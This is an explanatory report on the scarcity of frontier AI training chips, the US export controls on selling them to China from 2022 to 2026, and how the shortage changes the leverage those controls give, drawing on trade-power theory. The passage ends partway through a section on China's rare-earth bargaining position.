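# The shortage of frontier AI training chips and the leverage of chip export controls

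## AI training chips and the export controls on them

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic those models need. The most advanced accelerators are in short supply. Even American companies want more of them at the going price than the makers can deliver. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted their sale to China out of concern that they would strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence services.

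The shortage may increase the leverage that the United States gets from export controls, meaning what it can gain from a rival, or impose on it, by granting or withholding chips. If the world makes too few chips, a sale to a Chinese company may leave an American company without, and a Chinese company that the United States turns away may find no other seller. This argument could fail if exports use factory capacity that American buyers don't need, if China makes its own chips or gets American ones through smugglers and foreign data centres, or if good AI needs fewer chips than most people suppose.

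### What accelerators do

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers and repeatedly multiplies grids of them (matrices) by grids of parameters. The main processor of an ordinary computer handles a few such operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, handles thousands. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video game graphics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI work reduces to matrix multiplication. The same parallel design therefore suits it. In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added specialised matrix units to its GPUs. Each of the first units could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add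 steps.

An AI chip's speed is limited by how quickly data reaches its processor, so every leading accelerator carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

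Training sets a model's parameters. A program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, adjusts all the parameters to improve the prediction, and repeats this across trillions of words. Based on what Meta published, training the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's flagship chip at the time, the H100, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would have needed some 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them at once, which cuts the time to about ten weeks.

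Memory is a second reason for using many chips. That model's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Training also has to store several more numbers for every parameter. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have grown since. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. Chips do not speed up that fast, so the number of chips in a training run also has to rise, into the tens of thousands and beyond.

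Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, makes different demands from training. One copy of a model fits on a modest group of chips, and separate copies don't need to communicate, so a company can spread them over many sites. The model also produces text piece by piece, and the chips must read parameters from memory again for each piece, so memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Still, developers usually do research, training and inference on the same kinds of chips, and *AI Chip Users* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts all three together. A government that allows the export of a large batch of chips for inference has therefore usually made them available for training as well.

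### Two ways of measuring chips

American export rules set their thresholds in total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Here *M* is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 494 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Chips typically work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by *b* keeps a designer from inflating or hiding a chip's power through the choice of number format. If formats give different results, regulators use the highest one. They leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

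The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for instance, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

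| Nvidia chip | What it is | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Reduced chip for China, 2024 | about 2,370 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | Flagship from late 2022 | about 15,800 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory, 2024 | about 15,800 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | Next generation (Blackwell), late 2024 | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
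| Rubin | Generation after Blackwell, 2026 | up to 200,000 | up to 13 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The TPP values for the H100, H200 and B200 are based on 16-bit speeds listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Rubin row is less certain because it is based on a 4-bit speed from GPULoans' *NVIDIA Rubin R100*. The same page lists a 4-bit speed for the B200 that is more than twice what the B200's 16-bit speed would imply, so the Rubin numbers are best treated as upper limits.

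Both units measure theoretical arithmetic speed and ignore memory. The H100 and H200 therefore rate the same on both, although the H200 is clearly better at inference. The H20 rates at only about a fifteenth of a B200, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it much more useful for running models than for training them.

### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Nvidia shipped about 65% of the computing power from the main AI chip sellers in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%. AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs. Google and Amazon design their accelerators, called TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres and the customers who rent space in them.

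All four American companies have their accelerators made by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Sometimes another firm acts as an intermediary. According to Epoch AI, Google settles the overall design of a TPU, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. TSMC prints the processors on silicon discs known as logic wafers, which are classed by process generation (5, 4, 3 or 2 nanometres, smaller being newer). The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join processor and memory into one finished chip. A shortage of any one of wafers, memory or packaging can hold up the finished chip, and the bottleneck is whichever input limits production at a given time.

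Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The best-known AI developers mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. American buyers are therefore a broad group, and many of the chips they compete for are not used for frontier models.

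### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies the export controls. Data-centre chips fall under the classification 3A090.a if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of processor. The density test covers small, modern chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers to do the work of larger ones. The H100 and H200 have almost ten times the lower TPP threshold.

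Chips above the threshold can still be sold, but the seller needs a licence before shipping them to certain countries, including China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023 the requirement has also covered shipments to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries, even if the receiving office or data centre is elsewhere. The controls apply even though most of the chips are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which all makers of advanced chips use.

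The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, which in practice is close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. The review policy also affects how many companies apply, because they rarely seek licences they expect to be refused. When officials moved chips of the H200's class to case-by-case review, they expected about 100 more applications a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

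### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS restricted chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. This stopped sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China, and Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower links.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and added the test of density, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia answered with the H20.
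- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to HBM sold separately from a processor, which Chinese companies need for accelerators of their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the old HBM2 standard generally remained open to export and newer ones did not.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of licences for the whole world with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
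- April to August 2025: The Trump administration blocked the H20 and then allowed it again.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS carried this out in a rule of January 2026.
- November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

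The decision to allow H200 exports to China greatly raised the performance of the chips Nvidia could sell there. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, with the best one Nvidia could export to China. The B300 had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, the previous limit, but 3.54 times that of the H200. They calculate the same 3.54-fold gap for the 2022 rules. These ratios compare single chips, and a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the number of chips China may buy matters at least as much as their speed.

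Nvidia had designed the H20 to sit just under the limits of October 2023, which for weaker chips began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, worth more than $12 billion. In March 2025, while the chip was still legal, Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a notice from H3C, a large Chinese server maker. The notice said that H3C's H20 stock had almost run out and that it planned to serve its most profitable customers first. H3C later denied issuing the notice, but a distributor also told Reuters that H20s were scarce. Orders had jumped after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models that January.

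On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials were now restricting chips based on the features that make the H20 good at inference, not just on TPP. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences after all, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the United States 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

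Few chips were then exported to China. By October 2025, the United States had approved only limited quantities of H20 exports, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the chip and pressed companies not to buy it. In January 2026, they took a similar approach to the H200. The law firm Covington (2026) cited reports that Beijing had told several companies it would approve imports only in special cases, such as university research. Chinese officials might therefore block sales that American officials had licensed.

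## Why training chips are scarce even for American companies

American companies need no licence to buy the best accelerators for use at home, and the largest can afford them. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress said the five biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. They still can't get as many chips as they want, because the factories that make the parts are full and new ones take years to build.

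### What a bottleneck is

None of the three inputs (logic wafers, HBM and packaging) can replace another, so the number of finished chips, *N*, depends on whichever runs out first:

$$N = \min\left(\frac{W}{w},\ \frac{H}{h},\ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

Here *W*, *H* and *P* are the wafers, memory and packaging capacity available in a given period, and *w*, *h* and *p* are the amounts that one chip uses. Suppose a month's wafers are enough for 130 chips, the memory for 100 and the packaging for 110. The industry then makes 100 chips, and memory is the bottleneck. Extra wafers would not increase output, and 20% more memory would add only ten chips, because packaging would then run out.

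An expensive input isn't a bottleneck if buyers who pay the price can get more of it. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of about 75% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it could pay far more for wafers or memory and still make money on every chip. But its suppliers can't deliver much more this year at any price.

The shortage of finished chips can continue even as the bottleneck causing it moves from one input to another.

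### How the three inputs become a chip

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make advanced logic chips. It cuts each finished wafer into separate processors, called dies, and discards the faulty ones. AI dies are very large, so each wafer yields few of them and a single defect wastes a lot of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

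Memory companies make HBM by stacking eight or twelve thin layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and running connections vertically through the stack. Nvidia wants the newest generation, HBM4, to carry about 11 gigabits a second on each connection. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), found that the memory makers had trouble reaching this speed without throwing away too many stacks, and that Micron was the furthest behind.

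About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC packages the chips using a process called CoWoS, or "chip-on-wafer-on-substrate". It sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, which lets data pass between them much faster than a circuit board would. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a base that connects the chip to the rest of the computer. A packaging mistake can ruin a good processor and several good memory stacks.

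### Memory and packaging in 2025

According to Epoch AI, memory and packaging were the bottleneck in 2025. It compared the world's supply of each input with the amount that the four largest AI chip designers used.

| Input | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
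| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

No company publishes these shares, so the researchers estimated them. They first estimated how many chips each designer sold, mostly by dividing its revenue by likely prices. They then used the size and design of each chip to work out how much of each input went into it. For Nvidia and AMD, they also counted parts and unsold chips in stock. They measured each input over the period when factories were using it for 2025's chips, roughly September 2024 to August 2025 for logic. Many numbers, including wafer prices and the share of faulty dies, were uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a range, ran the calculation repeatedly with random values from those ranges, and took the median result.

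Makers of phones, laptops and other products used nearly nine-tenths of the advanced logic wafers, so an AI chip designer who needed more could probably have outbid some of them. Packaging had little spare capacity, because AI chips already used more than 90% of what the packaging lines could handle, according to Epoch AI.

The HBM share is weaker evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI started from Micron's estimates of the HBM market's size in dollars, which is roughly what customers spend. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, so their designers would account for nearly all of that spending even in a glut. Nvidia's own account is better evidence that memory was short. VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 call lists memory as a constraint, alongside chip factories, power and financing.

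Epoch AI also left out any stocks that Google and Amazon held, which probably makes its estimated shares slightly too low, and it relied on outside estimates for TSMC's packaging capacity. Errors of several percentage points are quite possible, but they would not close the gap between 12% and 90%.

### The move to 3-nanometre wafers in 2026

TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly. According to industry estimates that Epoch AI used, capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 at the end of 2024, and between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Specialist packaging companies such as Amkor and ASE can take on part of the work, and Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's rival packaging method for some of their chips.

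Meanwhile, designers were moving their accelerators to newer manufacturing processes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but its Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre one, as do Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD had already moved to 3 nanometres. Many of the other processors in AI servers were moving at the same time, including Nvidia's new Vera CPU and the switches that pass data between accelerators.

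Phones and laptops had been the main use for 3-nanometre wafers since TSMC began selling them in 2023. Chiam and colleagues calculated that AI would take just under 60% of the output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Combined orders from all customers would fill every line. They expected TSMC to run above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026 by getting extra wafers out of existing machines and moving some production steps to other factories. They concluded that wafers had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck.

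These percentages come from SemiAnalysis's model, and the one for 2027 is a forecast from March 2026. That forecast depends partly on phone makers moving to 2-nanometre wafers, which some of them planned to do anyway. The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers also affects some accelerators more than others. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026, and neither Blackwell nor the older H200 uses 3-nanometre wafers.

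By August, Nvidia was talking mostly about memory. Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. In November, Nvidia (2026) announced agreements to expand the supply of substrates and packaging. The most likely explanation is that several inputs are now close to their limits at the same time. If so, a larger supply of one would allow only a few more chips to be made before another ran out, as in the example with 110 chips' worth of packaging.

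### Why high prices have not ended the shortage

In most markets, a high price encourages producers to make more until the shortage disappears. Economists measure the strength of this response as the elasticity of supply:

$$E = \frac{\text{percentage change in output}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

At a supply elasticity of 1, a 10% price rise brings 10% more output. For advanced chips, the elasticity is close to zero over a few months, because factories running at full capacity can't make more at any price. It is higher over several years.

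Chip rents have risen sharply. On Nvidia's November call, Kress reported that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the call.

TSMC must build more cleanrooms, which are factory floors with almost no dust in the air, before it can install more chipmaking machines. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that the company would be unable to meet demand in full for two years. It was also slow to expand, as its annual investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, though the AI boom began at the end of 2022. Its caution is understandable, because an idle factory costs its owner billions of dollars.

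Buyers have few alternatives to TSMC. Its only competitors in the most advanced logic are Intel and Samsung, whose technology is behind. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and some of Nvidia's data-centre work, and a long shortage at TSMC may bring Samsung and Intel more customers. Chinese factories also face limits. A company that designs its own accelerator, as Google and Amazon do, depends less on Nvidia, but its chips draw on the same supply of wafers and HBM.

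HBM is hard to supply partly because it takes up so much wafer area. Each bit needs about three times as much area as a bit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much with HBM4. Memory makers therefore give up three or four bits of ordinary memory for each extra bit of HBM they make on the same lines. They did this on a large scale as AI demand grew, which made ordinary memory scarce.

The price of ordinary DRAM then rose until it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so, which removed the memory makers' main reason to convert more production lines to HBM. Buyers had already agreed HBM prices in contracts that did not reflect this change. Chiam and colleagues expected that accelerator companies would have to offer more for additional HBM, mostly in 2027, once the next price negotiations were complete.

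Each new accelerator needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the last. Nvidia put 50% more HBM on Rubin than on the first Blackwell chips, and plans to put about four times as much on Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, as on Rubin. HBM production could therefore grow considerably without supporting many more chips.

Adding capacity takes time even for simpler parts. The Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus agreed in November 2026 to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the additional capacity to be in place by the third quarter of 2028.

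Supply has nevertheless grown fast. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year before. Some of this growth came from more expensive products, but much of it must have come from selling more chips. TSMC increased its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years. Supply responds to demand with a delay of one to three years, and demand has kept growing in the meantime.

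### What fewer smartphones would free

The quickest way to make more accelerators would be to use wafers that other customers give up. Phone makers are the most likely to do so, because expensive memory raises phone prices and reduces sales. Chiam and colleagues put smartphone demand for 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 at 437,000. If TSMC gave 5% of these, or about 22,000 wafers, to AI chips, it could make roughly 0.1 million more Rubin chips or 0.3 million more TPUv7s. With 25%, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. The Rubin figures are rounded, and the 0.7 million figure implies that 5% would yield about 0.14 million.

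Each additional Rubin would also need 288 gigabytes of HBM. For 100,000 chips, that is 28.8 million gigabytes, a little under 1% of the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026. For 700,000 chips, it would be nearly 5%. Those shares are small, but customers have already contracted for HBM, so Nvidia would have to persuade a memory maker to produce more or another customer to accept less.

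A weak phone market would also free some memory. If sales of consumer devices fell by 10%, the devices would use about 11 billion fewer gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to almost a third of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would make only a third as many bits of HBM, so they could meet at most about a tenth of that demand. Memory makers could instead sell the ordinary memory to server companies, which want more of it and pay well. Chiam and colleagues also thought the memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%, in which case such a fall wouldn't add anything to the expected supply.

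The new Rubins would also need substrates and packaging. TSMC sized its packaging expansion to match its supply of 3-nanometre wafers, so it may not have much spare packaging capacity. In Nvidia's standard server rack, every two Rubins also share one Vera CPU, another 3-nanometre chip, which comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Those 22,000 wafers would therefore add at most 0.1 million Rubins, and possibly fewer unless the other suppliers could increase their output too.

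### Who gets the chips

Nvidia and its suppliers have raised some prices, but they also choose among their customers rather than letting prices rise until demand matches supply. They favour customers who commit early and in large amounts.

TSMC gives AI companies priority over phone makers. AI chips are larger and need more complicated packaging, so they bring in more money. They have also provided most of TSMC's recent growth, and the AI labs' spending commitments let chip designers promise orders years ahead. Phone makers that don't get enough 3-nanometre wafers have to keep selling older products or move to 2-nanometre chips early.

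Nvidia secures its share of supply by committing to purchases in advance. By August 2026 it had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory, including through a supply pact with SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the company's commitments at $390 billion, nearly as much as its revenue for the whole fiscal year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reported that Nvidia's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Commitments this large, which a smaller chip designer can't easily match, give suppliers the confidence to build factories and give Nvidia a claim on the output.

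Nvidia then has to divide the chips among its customers. It told investors in November that everyone pays the same price and that it looks first at whether a customer's site and funding are ready, 东方财富网 reported. This favours large, well-funded companies that plan ahead. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, arranged in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Every major cloud company had ordered Rubin systems by the month Nvidia began production shipments.

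Even these companies run short of chips. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said that customers were using all the Nvidia computing power in every cloud the company supplied. The biggest cloud companies were also supplementing their own data centres by renting from neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

According to Kress, the AI labs could attract more users and earn more if they had more compute. They also have trouble paying for it, because they are growing faster than their credit allows and lenders want long contracts or a strong balance sheet. OpenAI has nonetheless made or planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues thought it would have added more if it had had more chips.

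Small buyers have the hardest time. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster for its own use, and none had one free. The price of chips rented on demand, without a long contract, was rising even for the H100's generation.

Much of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which benefits when customers and investors believe that its chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis's search is a single case, but it is a buyer's firsthand experience. The rental prices are probably the best evidence, because customers who could easily get newer chips would have little reason to pay more for old ones.

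### How large the gap is in late 2026

In August, Kress forecast that Nvidia's revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028 and called this a "supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to much faster growth, which an analyst on the call took to mean about 100%. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reported that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand, which seems to confuse the growth rate with the share of demand met. If Nvidia sells 100 units this year and customers want 200 next year, 70% growth means it delivers 170, or 85% of demand.

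Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Kress took over temporarily. A few days later she raised the forecast to 75%, which 东方财富网 attributed partly to additional supply. Fiscal 2028 runs until January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

Nvidia's results allow a rough estimate of the gap in dollars. The company took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October and expected about $130 billion in the next one (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That would bring revenue for fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion. The following year, revenue would reach roughly $740 billion with 75% growth and almost $850 billion with 100% growth. The difference of a little over $100 billion is about an eighth of what customers want to buy.

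This estimate could be too low or too high. Huang said in August that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher" than 70%, but he gave no number. But customers made their forecasts before Nvidia's next price increases, which take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Those increases also mean the number of chips will grow more slowly than revenue.

Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Chiam and colleagues estimated that TSMC would fall short for two years, until about the same time in early 2028. Both dates are the earliest the shortage might end, and a further rise in demand would push them back.

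### Whether power, buildings or hoarding are the real limit

Chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which are also hard to get. Huang told investors that companies often have to secure land, power and the shell of a building two or three years in advance. Nvidia took the readiness of data centres into account in its November forecast. The cause of the shortage matters for export policy, because if American companies had enough chips but too little electricity, they would lose little when Nvidia sold some chips abroad.

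High rents for old chips don't show whether power or new chips are scarce, because a chip that is already running has its power connection and its rent would rise in either case. Customers are also renewing their contracts for old chips for several years, which is more informative. Nvidia claims that a Rubin system does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the best Blackwell system. Even if the true number is much lower, a company short of electricity would want to remove its H100s and use their power for newer chips. The renewals therefore suggest that customers can't get enough new chips, but they aren't proof, since many older data centres would need expensive rebuilding before they could cool a Rubin rack.

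TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full, which also suggests that chips are a tighter constraint than power. If chips were piling up in warehouses for lack of power, buyers would probably cut their orders. Chiam and colleagues describe data-centre power as one of the main constraints in earlier years and silicon as the main one in 2026.

Power and construction still delay individual companies. Nvidia serves ready sites first, which shows that some customers aren't ready. As long as others are ready, a delay at one site changes who receives chips but not how many are delivered. Power would become the general limit only if there were too few finished sites for all the chips that Nvidia and its competitors could make. The evidence doesn't rule this out for particular regions or later years.

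Hoarding may also contribute to the shortage. In past chip shortages, some buyers ordered more than they needed to be sure of getting enough, and orders collapsed once supply recovered. Today's long advance bookings could include similar over-ordering. Kress's statement that all Nvidia chips in the cloud are in use only partly addresses this, because a customer can rent a chip and leave it idle.

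Data on AI use are more helpful. On the November call, 东方财富网 reported, Kress said that the price of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, had dropped by almost 60% since May. Weekly use of open models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, was 35 times as high as a year earlier. Nvidia selected these numbers, and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but the numbers suggest that people are using a large share of the chips for actual work.

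A better reason to doubt that the demand will last is that Nvidia pays for some of it. In *NVIDIA Earnings*, the economist DeLong (2026) asked whether the company is meeting demand or creating it. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs and is guaranteeing part of the cost of other projects. Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028. On the forecasts above, that is about $185 billion, well above the estimated $100 billion or so by which demand exceeds supply.

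Nvidia says that the labs' sales are growing fast and that it could redirect the chips to other customers if a lab failed. Both points are reasonable, and not all of the $185 billion in demand is artificial. But if the labs lost their funding and a little more than half of that demand disappeared, the shortage could end without any new factories. Until something like that happens, the labs will compete with other American buyers for the same chips, regardless of who funds their purchases.

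## What withholding chips can achieve, and how a shortage changes it

American companies want to buy more accelerators than suppliers can deliver, so the United States probably gives up less than usual when it refuses to sell some to China. How much the refusal achieves depends on the government's goal.

### Denial, dependence and bargaining

Export controls can provide three kinds of leverage: denial, dependence and bargaining. Denial leaves the rival with less compute, so its companies must train smaller models, serve fewer users, or accept slower training and service. Dependence means the rival continues to need the seller's chips. If Chinese companies build their data centres and write their software for Nvidia chips, a later cut-off would hurt them badly, so their government may act more carefully. In bargaining, the seller's government trades access to chips for something else, such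 as lower tariffs or a supply of minerals.

These aims conflict. Selling China chips to keep it dependent also adds to its compute. A complete ban denies China as much compute as possible, but it leaves nothing more to threaten and gives Chinese buyers a strong reason to look for another supplier. A control that negotiators trade away no longer limits China's compute.

### The power to interrupt trade

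The classic account of how trade gives one country power over another is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which describes two effects. The supply effect is what a country gains from the goods themselves, as when imported oil or steel makes its army stronger. The influence effect comes from the power to stop trading. If a partner profits from the trade and would need years to replace it, its government has a reason to do what the other country wants, even without an open threat.

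Germany in the 1930s was Hirschman's main case. By 1938 it bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria provided less than 2% of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a minor nuisance for Germany. Other economists ignored the book at the time, as Barry Eichengreen recounted in 2026, but it is now a founding text of "geoeconomics", the study of how states use trade for political ends.

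In Hirschman's terms, a country that denies chips to a rival takes away the rival's supply effect. Dependence and bargaining both rely on the influence effect, which is strongest when the rival would lose much more than the seller. In an ordinary market, a chip company that loses its Chinese customers loses income, which may make its government hesitate. In a shortage, the company can sell to someone else, so carrying out the threat costs little money and the threat is more credible. The shortage also weakens Chinese buyers' position, because other foreign makers have no spare chips to sell them.

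Threatening to withhold chips gives influence only if Chinese companies are buying them. A shortage could weaken their dependence over time. If American buyers take nearly all the chips, Chinese companies will get used to working without them, and the threat will lose much of its force.

The United States may also be weaker in such contests than its size suggests. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their work covers trade in general, and advanced chips may well be an exception, so the findings matter more once a dispute spreads to other goods.

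### Control of a hub

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks. To save money, companies tend to send their business through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a service based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it to make payments faster and safer, but its wide use also gave governments a way to cut a country's banks off from much of world finance.

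To use a hub in this way, a government needs physical or legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can act on that authority. The United States had to work with its European allies to use SWIFT. On the internet, it could get information from American companies without allied help, but it had no institutions that could order those companies to cut off another state.

Advanced chips meet both conditions fairly well. Production depends on TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a few toolmakers. Most of these companies are outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends American authority to what they make, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue or refuse licences. BIS also learns from licence applications who wants the chips and for what purpose, which is a modest panopticon effect.

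Chips differ from payment messages in ways that weaken the chokepoint. A bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service immediately, while a data centre cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has. Smugglers can also carry chips across a border. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to resist change in the short to medium term, but they note that Germany worked on wireless technology in response to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War.

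The United States could deny China advanced chips even if they were plentiful, as long as every maker depended on American technology. A shortage changes who gets the chips that China doesn't, and how much the seller loses.

### Chips and rare earths in the bargaining of 2025 and 2026

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined such power by the bargaining advantage a position in a network can bring. China has a strong position too. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets for motors, missiles and electronics.

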